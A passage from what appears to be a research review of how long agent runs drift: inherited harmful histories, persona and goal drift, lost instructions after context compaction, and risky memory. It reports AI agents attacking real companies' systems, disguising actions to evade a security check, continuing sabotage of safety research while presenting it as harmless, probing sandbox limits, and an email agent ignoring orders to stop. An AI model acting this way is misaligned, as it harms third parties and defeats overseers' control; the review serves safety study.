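| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

The neutral results are evidence against a simple habit theory, in which past actions alone make similar actions more likely. With three harmful actions in the record and no instruction to continue, the four strongest Claude and GPT models always chose a safe option.

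Opus 4.7 is one of those four, yet in the July incidents it attacked a real company although nobody had told it to be consistent. It had a record of more than 1,800 of its own actions there and a goal it had not reached, whereas *History Anchors* gave it three sentences written by someone else. An unfinished task may push an agent to continue, much as the extra sentence did, but this experiment can't show that.

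The extra sentence alone was not enough to cause harm. When Rodríguez Salgado combined it with a history of three safe actions, no model chose a harmful action in more than 8 per cent of scenarios. The number of past harmful actions needed to change behaviour varied between models. Replacing one safe action with a harmful one raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of harmful choices from 4 to 100 per cent. GPT-5.5's rate stayed at 3 per cent or less with one harmful action in the history but reached 76 per cent with two.

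Some models extended the strategy in the record instead of only copying past actions. In one scenario, a graduate student had discarded inconvenient survey responses, and the student's adviser asked for the raw data. Of the 13 models that chose a harmful action when told to be consistent, nine chose to backdate a document so that the exclusions would look planned from the start.

Rodríguez Salgado suggests that models treat the history as a demonstration of how this agent acts. But the second prompt ordered them to do that, so the result may have as much to do with obeying a bad instruction as with habit. Obedience could also explain why the smallest models changed least, if they are worse at following instructions. Telling models directly to choose a harmful option, with no history, would help show how much the history contributes.

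A habit theory may better explain the behaviour of Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which often chose harmful actions under the neutral prompt. However, the safe-history control always included the consistency instruction, so we don't know what they would have chosen after a harmless history and a neutral prompt. When Rodríguez Salgado rearranged the options, Gemini's rate of harmful choices under the neutral prompt fell from 76 to 47 per cent.

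All of these histories were fabricated, each scenario ended after one decision, and the models answered with reasoning turned off wherever their providers allowed it. The results therefore provide little evidence about what a model would do after seeing the consequences of its choice or when allowed to reason first.

*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) also found that bad conduct does not simply lead to more of it. In the experiment, eight smaller models each played a named person who had to decide, for example, how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. The prompt described a good, neutral or bad deed from that person's past, unrelated to the decision. Good deeds generally made the most ethical choice more likely. Bad deeds had a much smaller effect, and in one model they made the ethical choice more likely, as if the person were making up for the past.

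Whether an agent repeats a past action seems to depend more on how similar the two decisions are than on whether the past action was good or bad. Tian and colleagues found that violations were more common when the item the agent had correctly released was more similar to the restricted one, for instance when two refunds were closer in amount. An agent that has moved two appointments without asking may therefore be more likely to move a third without asking, but there is less reason to expect it to start lying about expenses.

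### Taking over another model's sabotage

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tests whether models start sabotaging research and whether they continue sabotage that has already begun. The models worked as research agents inside a simulated AI company. In the first test, they began each task from scratch, and none of the four models sabotaged the work in any of the 297 scenarios. In the second, they continued from a record in which the agent had already begun to sabotage the research. A separate model had generated these records, which included the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and the researchers cut them off at various points.

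Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none. A record of sabotage evidently makes further sabotage more likely for the first three models.

The overall risk also depends on how often agents encounter such records. The first test suggests that agents seldom create them themselves, though if each scenario counts as one trial, finding no cases in 297 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 per cent. UK AISI also points out that when several models share research work, one could inherit a record that another produced.

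When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage after a record that included reasoning about it, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless in its output in 65 per cent of cases. The figure was between 5 and 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and UK AISI does not know why the models differ. When asked, all the models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use, so they may have behaved better in the tests than they would in real use.

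A model may also notice that it did not write the history it has been given. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models records of badly misaligned actions, let them continue, and then asked whether the earlier messages were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said that 88 per cent of them were not. If a model is less likely to continue a history it does not recognise as its own, tests with forged histories will underestimate how often it would continue a genuine one.

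The 88 per cent figure may partly reflect a tendency to deny responsibility for bad behaviour, since the researchers had no genuine records of such behaviour for comparison. They therefore also forged answers to harmless questions, such as whether the model preferred independent or blockbuster games. Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 per cent of the forgeries that contradicted its usual preference, depending on the method, and never flagged a genuine answer as forged.

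A model's ability to spot an edited record is a poor guide to how much the record influences it. When the researchers wrote the opening words of its answer, Opus 4.5 recognised the forgery but still went along with it in 28 per cent of cases, and resisted the forgery without recognising it in another 12 per cent.

Anthropic also replayed three records of real incidents with nine Claude models. It cut each record just before the original model took harmful actions, then gave it to each of the nine models for a single turn. The table shows approximately how often each model declined to go ahead.

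| Record | Model that produced it | The other eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, before committing to the malicious package | 23% | 53–100% |
| Internal research model, before approaching neighbouring systems | near 0% | near 0–85% |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | 17% | 20–82% |

In each case, the model that had produced the record was the least likely to decline, or among the least likely. Models may follow their own records more readily than other models' records, as the experiment with rewritten authorship also suggests. But Anthropic chose these records because the models that produced them had gone wrong, so those models would probably do badly in this comparison even if authorship made no difference. A fairer test would use ordinary records from every model and check whether each model continues its own records more often than other models continue them.

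## How a model's character and goals drift during a long run

An agent that copies its past actions mostly repeats actions like those already in its record. A long run may also change the agent more broadly, so that it acts in ways it hasn't before. For example, the office agent might begin to flatter its impatient manager and play down bad news, although it did neither at first. One such change is persona drift, in which a model moves away from the character its developer trained it to have. In goal drift, the agent stops pursuing the goal in its instructions, whether or not its character changes.

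### The assistant as one of many characters

Language models learn to continue text by and about all kinds of people. Suppose that in a story, a woman asks an old colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story, a model needs some idea of what such a man would do. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training keeps and uses this ability. The developer trains the model to write the lines of one character, a helpful AI assistant, and users then talk to that character. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers and are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

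If Marks and colleagues are right, a model uses the text in its context as evidence about which character is speaking. In one demonstration, researchers wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned a secret goal that it should not reveal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that training had encouraged this goal. More likely, the opening words suited a familiar fictional AI, and the model continued in that role.

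An agent writes much of its own context, so it might change its own role in the same way. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business and told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. While playing Pokémon, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking, and it tended to make worse decisions when it did. But a difficult stretch of the game could have caused both.

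### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character in the internal activity of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts for each role, giving 1,200 answers per role. It also gave 1,200 answers as its usual self. A second model checked which answers fitted the role, and the researchers discarded the rest.

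As a model writes, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the answers in a role to get one vector for that role. The Assistant Axis is then a simple difference:

v = (average for the usual assistant) − (average over all the roles).

They also calculated, without reference to the assistant, the direction along which the roles differed most from one another. This direction was close to v in all three models. The usual assistant was near one end, with roles such as consultant and reviewer, and bards and ghosts were near the other.

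The researchers place a reply on the axis by averaging the activation h over the reply and projecting that average onto v, written ⟨h, v⟩. A higher value means the activation looks more like the assistant's.

Changing this value also changes what the model does. When prompted to act as an economist, Qwen normally still said that Alibaba had developed it, but when Lu and colleagues pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. The axis also exists in models that have not had assistant training, where it favours helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches. This fits the idea that training selects and refines a character the model could already produce.

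To see how the position changes during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. When the user wanted help with coding or writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed within their usual range. They moved much further from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

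The content of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where it was before. If so, a few routine technical questions should reverse persona drift.

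One of the conversations suggests that this can happen. Qwen had been playing a broker who helps with insider trading, but it returned to its usual range after several requests for ordinary explanations. It had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but in half of the reruns it now refused to answer one about getting a fake passport. The statistics are less conclusive, because a late message in a therapy conversation also contains a lot of information about the messages before it.

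### How far the axis predicts harm

A model that has left the assistant character is not necessarily dangerous. To measure how closely leaving the character is tied to harmful answers, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges in which a model played a role, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between the model's position in the opening exchange and its rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52 in size, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation.

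Models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, how often they did depended heavily on the role they were playing. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A model's position on the axis can therefore show that it has left its usual character, but doesn't reliably identify the new one.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether keeping a model near the assistant end would prevent harm. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum value τ for the projection and changes the activation to

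h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v has length 1. If τ is 10 and the projection is 7, this adds 3v and brings the projection up to 10. If the projection is already 12, nothing changes. The researchers set τ at about the assistant's typical value and applied the limit in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

This cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent when users tried to jailbreak the models by assigning them a role. Scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. But these jailbreaks had worked 65 to 88 per cent of the time without the limit, so many would still succeed with it. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the value of τ by comparing results on these same tests, which may make the method look slightly better than it is. None of the tests involved an agent using tools.

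### Whether the user or the conversation causes the drift

A user can push a model out of character on purpose, either with a single jailbreak or by escalating slowly. A model can also drift out of character because of the conversation's content, without anyone intending it. Only this unintended drift clearly resembles an agent leading itself into an unsafe state, and even then the user supplies much of the content.

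In one case, a simulated user in emotional distress grew attached to Llama. The model was cautious at first, later claimed a special relationship with the user, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts without recognising them as an emergency. In another, Qwen promised to be an isolated user's constant companion. A promise like that could deepen the user's isolation, which would affect their next message and draw the model further out of character.

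These conversations don't show how strong such a loop is. Lu and colleagues replayed the conversations with activation capping but kept the user's messages the same. The capped models suggested contact with other people, so the messages alone did not force the harmful replies. But a real user would probably have responded differently to the better replies, and the replay leaves that effect out.

### Models that talk to themselves

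When two copies of a model talk to each other, the user has almost no part in the conversation. Anthropic tested this with Claude Opus 4 and reported the results in the model's system card, or safety report, in May 2025. It gave the copies minimal prompts, such as telling them they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, they soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then turned to effusive thanks and spiritual language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, sometimes expressed in emoji or blank space. Anthropic had not trained the model to behave this way. It called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to fall into.

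In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander compares this to having an AI copy a picture over and over, which tends to end in a caricature. A bias too slight to notice in one copy builds up over many. As a rough illustration, if each reply were 5 per cent more effusive than the one before, the model would be more than four times as effusive after 30 replies. Users and tools usually bring in new material that interrupts this process, but a second instance of the model adds the same bias again.

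Even when automated safety tests gave Opus 4 a task or a role, about 13 per cent of conversations reached the blissful state within 50 turns. In one, a tester tried to elicit dangerous behaviour. The model began by planning a hidden criminal network but ended with short Zen-like phrases, so in this case drift led it away from a harmful role. When the copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns on average, typically before the spiritual phase began. An agent that stops when its work is finished may also avoid the later stages.

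A user who contributes almost nothing can have a similar effect. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested what the model did when the user repeatedly sent only "hi". After about seven confused turns, the model typically began writing stories, fun facts or newsletters. It made these more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns, often building to a climax at a round number. Eventually its replies shrank to an emoji or two, or to "hi".

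Where such a conversation ends up depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, at about 72 per cent. For Opus 4.6 it was performativity, at about 46 per cent, and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself, at about 50 per cent. Opus 4's figure for consciousness was about 35 per cent, far below what the 2025 card reported, perhaps because the later tests used different prompts and counted topics differently.

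*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) found something similar in models from several companies. Two copies of a model debated each of 20 controversial topics, mostly for 20 turns. Different models' debates started out alike, but each model's debates moved towards its own characteristic style, even when both copies had neutral roles. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

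Ko and Geiping's score for the separation between these end points is less convincing than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But that distance includes the spread of both models, so the score can't fall below 1, and two identical groups would score 2. Four of the eight models they list scored below 2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 4.08.

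When different models debated each other, Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners towards its own habit of commenting on the conversation, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. A team of agents may therefore drift towards the habits of one member. However, these experiments measured style and opinions, so they provide little evidence about whether the drift would lead to harmful actions.

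### Persona drift in coding sessions

Lu and colleagues found the least drift in practical work, which is what most agents do. But their coding conversations were short, and their models used neither tools nor extended reasoning. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real, donated sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. They copied each session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A fresh model might say it has no preferences, but one that had read a long session might name Python.

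Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant style. Ding and colleagues compared each model's score with its score after meaningless filler of the same length. In the main test, 23 models read one session of 9,643 agent steps, and 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 points lower, and Opus 4.1 showed almost no change. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 1.20 points lower and GPT-6 hardly changed.

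This shift was already present at the first measurement and declined slightly over the rest of the session. Compaction changed the score by only 0.03 points on average. Sessions on unrelated tasks and sessions in shuffled order had similar effects, which suggests that the models were responding to agent transcripts in general, whatever the agent had done in them.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 0.165 points according to the main judge, but five different judges disagreed on whether its score rose or fell. The model gave nearly normal answers throughout when asked whether it was an AI.

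A coding agent that says it likes Python is not dangerous in itself. The real sessions did not make the agents' next tool calls less accurate, and sometimes made them more accurate. Ding and colleagues attribute the improvement to useful information about the task. Persona drift does occur in coding work, but there is little evidence so far that it makes a coding agent unsafe.

### Agents that lose sight of their goal

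An agent can keep an ordinary assistant manner and still end up pursuing the wrong goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave the agent one of two conflicting goals, maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. Emails and news reports then pressed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

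The researchers measured drift as

φ_b − φ_e,

where φ_b is the share of its budget that the agent invested according to its goal without pressure, and φ_e is the share with pressure. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had the highest scores. A human manager might also have given some weight to emails from the fund's own investors, so part of this may be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. A prompt that called profit the "one and only goal" reduced the drift considerably.

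In the experiment closest to self-steering, the agent had to pursue profit for a set period as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and then switch back. An office agent faces a similar problem if it must first book a room and then find a date that suits everyone, because it may keep protecting the booking when it should be looking for a date.

GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of chasing profit, and every model drifted more when it had chased profit for longer. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when it had chased profit for 64 steps first. The agents more often failed to sell the profitable, high-emission stocks they already held, despite instructions to do so.

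Newer models drift much less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the original goal.

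These agents did not produce a bad record themselves under the same pressure, so the danger is greatest when they inherit one from another agent, for example when a company starts a long task with a cheap model and finishes it with a better one. The danger may also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room where agents had to put insured patients first, most of the models recovered after taking over.

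An agent's own record can also cause problems when its instructions change. When Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal with the emissions goal after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to switch. Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason first. The researchers edited the original instructions without announcing the change, so a model that failed to switch may not have noticed it.

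In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) had each agent work through 12 coding tasks under a rule that favoured one value over another. The code included comments with arguments against the rule. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by not rechecking users' login credentials. GPT-5 mini followed it at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task.

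The agent had drifted towards better security, and drift towards security or privacy was the most common pattern. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, since comments sometimes led it to stop anonymizing users' data. The results don't show whether run length mattered by itself, because the agents also read more hostile comments as the run went on. Those comments were part of the test, so the environment caused this drift more than the agent's own conduct did.

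### Do instructions simply fade?

A simpler explanation for drift is that instructions lose influence as the context grows, because a model divides its attention over everything it reads and the opening instructions become a smaller part of that. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews the evidence for this, including a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. OpenAI's finding that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs is also consistent with this explanation.

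Fading can't explain all of the drift, however. If a prompt telling a model to play a pirate loses influence, the model should return to its usual assistant character. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, the models moved away from that character even though they had no system prompt that could fade. In the coding sessions, the comparison with filler of equal length suggests that content mattered as well as length.

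Goal drift seems to depend little on distance from the instructions, although fading is a more plausible cause here because the goal is stated there. Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit-seeking period with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and drift was much lower in nearly every case. A model can probably ignore a repeated token more easily than a long record of real trades, though, so the test may understate the effect of fading.

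The researchers then replaced the agent's own messages with random text, and its drift score rose with the number of random messages. They took this as only suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. An agent that copies random text can't call its tools, so it gets the highest drift score even though it hasn't adopted another goal.

Models that prioritize their system prompt over the user don't always resist drift better, which suggests that weak attention to instructions is not the main cause of drift. Menon and colleagues tested which models prioritize the system prompt by having a user directly contradict it. The two GPT-5 models always followed the system prompt, and Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user, yet it resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B in the other experiments.

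## How actions change the environment and the notes an agent later reads

Drift and habit act through the text in an agent's context, so a new session with an empty context should remove them. But an agent also changes things that outlast its context. It moves meetings, spends money and breaks machines, and it writes summaries, notes and instructions for later use. The next session starts with those changes in place and often reads the notes.

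### How an obstacle widens the search

When an agent can't finish a task in the expected way, it can stop, ask for help or try something else. If it keeps trying, it tends to use up the ordinary options and then turn to stranger ones. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment described three incidents, besides that of Mythos 5, in which a Claude model ended up attacking systems unrelated to its task. All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside partner. As in the Mythos 5 run, the model had internet access by mistake and the prompts listed no permitted targets.

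In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible. It gave its target a network address that clashed with another machine's, which made the target unreachable. The model recognised this and used a command to abandon the task, but another configuration error stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

Meanwhile, the model looked for other permitted routes to the target, then explored its environment and found a way onto the internet. There it got into a third party's machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise. A password in a file gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed the machine's settings to make access easier, and read one person's personal information. The session ended when the model used up its token budget.

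The model's first decision was right, and the model might well have passed a test of how it reacts to an impossible task. But the exit didn't work, so the run continued, and each further step gave the model another chance to choose something worse.

The internal research model had spent about 470 actions on a target machine that it could reach only through a gateway. The exercise then shut that machine down automatically after 24 hours. At action 486 the model found that its target was down and started looking for the machine. After wrongly deciding that the internet was a replica, it scanned the network addresses around its old target and mistook machines belonging to unrelated organisations for other competitors' targets. It tried to enter several and got into one, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script.

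Opus 4.7's target kept working, but the model couldn't find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real company with almost the same name. Within about a hundred more actions, it had downloaded the email addresses of the real company's users, read their data and deleted an account. It stopped when the real company's server no longer responded.

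Long runs are more likely than short ones to involve a task that can't be done. Suppose one task in 100 is impossible, and an agent that never gives up finishes 99 per cent of the possible ones within 500 actions. About half of the runs still going after 500 actions will be attempts at impossible tasks. An agent that gives up readily would seldom reach 500 actions.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not covered this situation, a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope.

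Even a correct view of the situation may not end the search. Anthropic replayed the period in which the internal research model was testing its internet connection, and showed it only unambiguous signs that the internet was real. The model never attacked the real targets in these replays. But it always went on to look for other targets that might be simulated, which gave it new chances to mistake a real system for a fake one. (An accepted way to quit changed its behaviour a great deal, as a later section describes.)

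These incidents don't show how often an obstacle leads to harm. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity, but probably very few of those runs combined a blocked task with an open internet connection.

Simulated tasks give a better idea of how often agents try to cross their limits, at least under pressure. Anthropic built tasks in software engineering, data work and system operations that a model could not finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Agents therefore don't always try to cross their limits when a task is blocked, but some do even without orders to attack something.

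OpenAI saw the same pattern in the long-running model that posted to GitHub against instructions. In another task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to obtain them. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was doing to evade the check. It wrote that this was its purpose, both to the user and in its reasoning.

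In later replays of the model's work with new safeguards in place, a resource it had been using disappeared. The model began exploring other machines belonging to the same employee, and tried unsuccessfully to enter some belonging to colleagues. OpenAI judged this to be low severity, but the first steps were much like those of Anthropic's research model, which also lost something it was using and looked for it nearby.

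### Traces that other runs find

The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four separate runs of one exercise, and the model attacked the same real company in all four. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found user accounts with names that referred to capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them there.

An account like that makes a real company look more like part of an exercise. Late in the run, the model reasoned that the exercise's creator had added a user to the database as the answer. Nobody has established that the leftover accounts gave it this idea. If they did, the model treated traces of a break-in from another run as evidence that breaking in was allowed, even though the two runs shared no context.

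In the two-context example, 25 short runs were much safer than one long run because each started fresh. Runs start fresh only if something restores the environment between them. Otherwise, a mistake from the third run may still be there in the twentieth.

An agent's changes can also reach agents at other companies. OpenAI quickly closed the submission its model had made to the GitHub contest through a sandbox breach, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of these came from Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. Opus 4.7 found the OpenAI model's method, built on it and gave credit, and no harm came of this.

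### What a summary leaves out

Compaction gives an agent a more direct way to change its own inputs, because anything the summary omits is missing from every later step.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to an agent running on OpenClaw, a platform for agents that work continuously on a user's own computer. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue said the agent then lost her original instruction.

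The agent began clearing out old emails. Over the next few minutes, Yue went from asking what it was doing to ordering it in capitals to stop (Willison, 2026), but the agent carried on. She reportedly had to shut it down from the computer it was running on (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*, 2026).

The explanation is Yue's own and may be incomplete. She had earlier deleted instructions to be proactive from the agent's files, and she wasn't sure she had found them all. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent didn't stop when she told it to, since she sent those messages after the compaction. Perhaps it didn't read new messages until it had finished a batch of commands, or perhaps it read them and continued the pattern of its earlier actions.

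*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives a very similar example. A user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act yet, and at first the agent complies. The summary then leaves out the restriction and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. Because the agent still seems to be doing the same job, the user has little reason to suspect that anything is missing. In every setting the paper tested, at most 28.6 per cent of the restrictions that users had set in real coding work survived compaction.

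Restrictions seem especially easy to lose. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction in real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times as often as descriptions of what to build. This is probably because an agent needs the description at every step, but a prohibition matters only when the agent is about to break it. The prohibition may also appear only in the user's message, while the half-finished program shows what the agent is building.

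The same paper found that when an agent started with three rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The first compaction therefore removed about a third of the rules, while each later one removed an average of only about 7 per cent of those that remained. A rule that survives the first compaction will probably survive the next few as well.

*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this kind of loss from the fading of instructions in a long context. A model that pays closer attention can follow a faded rule, because it is still in the text, but not a deleted one. Many safeguards assume that the rule will be in the model's context when it decides, and compaction can remove it without anyone noticing. The paper also shows that an attacker can influence compaction so that it drops a legitimate rule.

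Mythos 5's two compactions suggest that a summary can change what a model will say about its situation, as well as which rules it has. After the first compaction, the model almost stopped acknowledging that its actions might affect the real world. After the second, it acknowledged this again in about a third of its replies.

These jumps came from a single run, so they may partly reflect chance differences between the two summaries. Researchers could check this by generating many versions of each summary and asking the same question after every one. The second jump also did little to improve safety. As before, the model's stated beliefs changed much more than its actions, and it spent the rest of the session trying to publish another malicious package.

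### Notes that gain authority

A summary usually serves a single task, but many agents also keep notes for later ones. The internal research model had a file of notes to itself. When Anthropic questioned it about its bias, the model wrote in one reply that the evidence didn't support its theory of a simulated internet, and that it would rewrite the relevant part of the file. If Anthropic hadn't asked, the mistaken theory could have stayed in the notes after the reasoning behind it had left the context.

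Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, distinguish permission to store a piece of text from the text's authority to influence a later action. An agent may reasonably write down that a manager approved a purchase last week. If it reads this note in a later session as approval for purchases in general, it gives the unchanged text more authority than it had. Chen and colleagues argue that harmless information often becomes unsafe because an agent reuses it more widely than the original circumstances justified.

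Counting an agent's failures month by month can't alone show whether ordinary notes make it less safe over time, because its work may change too. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Remembering More, Risking More* with the emails of an employee at Enron, an energy company heading for collapse. As the emails became more numerous and more sensitive, violations accumulated both for an agent with memory and for one without.

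They therefore kept the test requests fixed and varied only the memory. They built a memory from an agent's first ℓ interactions, froze it, and gave the agent the same 40 requests with and without it. They repeated this every 200 interactions. Let U(x, ℓ) be 1 if the agent's response to request x is unsafe with the memory and safe without it, and if the unsafe content can be traced to something in the memory. Otherwise it is 0. The rate of violations due to memory is then the average over the N requests,

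q(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ U(x, ℓ).

The main tests used the Enron emails and two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar's office. Each simulated office had a history of about 4,000 harmless interactions. For most of the eight memory systems, q rose as the history grew. In the simulated offices, it reached about 0.3 to 0.5 for systems that searched the whole history by topic, and stayed at about 0.1 to 0.2 for a system that mostly kept recent items. These rates are much higher than an office should expect, because the tests used requests that had already caused at least one system to fail. Randomly chosen requests gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

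Some of the violations were simple leaks, such as giving one patient another patient's details. Others came from the summaries. In one example, the memory held two emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other offering a different employee £25,000. The system summarised them as severance payments of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

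Shuffling the interactions left most of the upward trend in place, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order. Much of that material also came from other people's requests and emails. The office results therefore support the claim that a growing history is risky more strongly than the claim that one mistake by an agent leads to the next.

A second experiment comes closer to an agent steering itself. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave agents 20 software tasks in which an agent had saved a note on how to do a job and later followed it. Following the note carelessly would expose passwords or other credentials. They kept the note the same and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine records. In all seven combinations of model and platform they tested, agents exposed credentials more often as the amount of routine text grew, and no agent pointed out the problem.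 GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10 per cent on OpenClaw and 30 per cent on a similar platform.

The gap between 10 and 30 per cent is only four of the 20 tasks, so it is a rough measure. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra text drew attention away from safety instructions, and that it made handling credentials seem normal because many of the records dealt with configurations and services. Filler on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help separate these two explanations.

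### Lessons that reproduce their own errors

Some agents also turn their experience into general rules. After several successful bookings, an office agent might conclude that it should always book the room first and confirm the date later. Following this rule in new tasks adds more examples of booking first to its records. When the agent next looks through those records for lessons, it may arrive at the same rule again, even if somebody has deleted the original.

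Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this cycle "error reproduction". They tested whether stored lessons do more harm than good by running three open models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Each agent practiced for ten rounds, then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. The table shows average success across the nine combinations of model and task type.

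| What the agent kept | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Records of past runs, with temporary advice written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |
| Records of past runs only | 53.5% |
| Records and the lessons drawn from them | 49.3% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |

In tests by Wang and colleagues, adding stored lessons to the raw records made the agents worse on average. Some memory was still better than none, as an agent with no memory of earlier tasks averaged only about 41 per cent.

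A more direct comparison kept the method of writing advice the same and varied only whether the agent stored the advice or discarded it after the task. Meta's Llama 4 Scout succeeded on 26.7 per cent of the household tasks when it stored the advice and 54.7 per cent when it discarded it. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 92.7 and 96.0 per cent. These differences could arise without a cycle of reproduced errors, because advice that fits one task may not fit the next.

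The evidence for the cycle is weaker. For each new lesson, Wang and colleagues traced which earlier lessons the agent had in its context during the run the new one came from. Doubtful new lessons were associated with doubtful old ones, but a difficult kind of task could produce both. The experiments also measured success, not safety, so they don't show that an agent would reproduce a harmful rule as readily as an unhelpful one.

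### Useful skills and harmful requests

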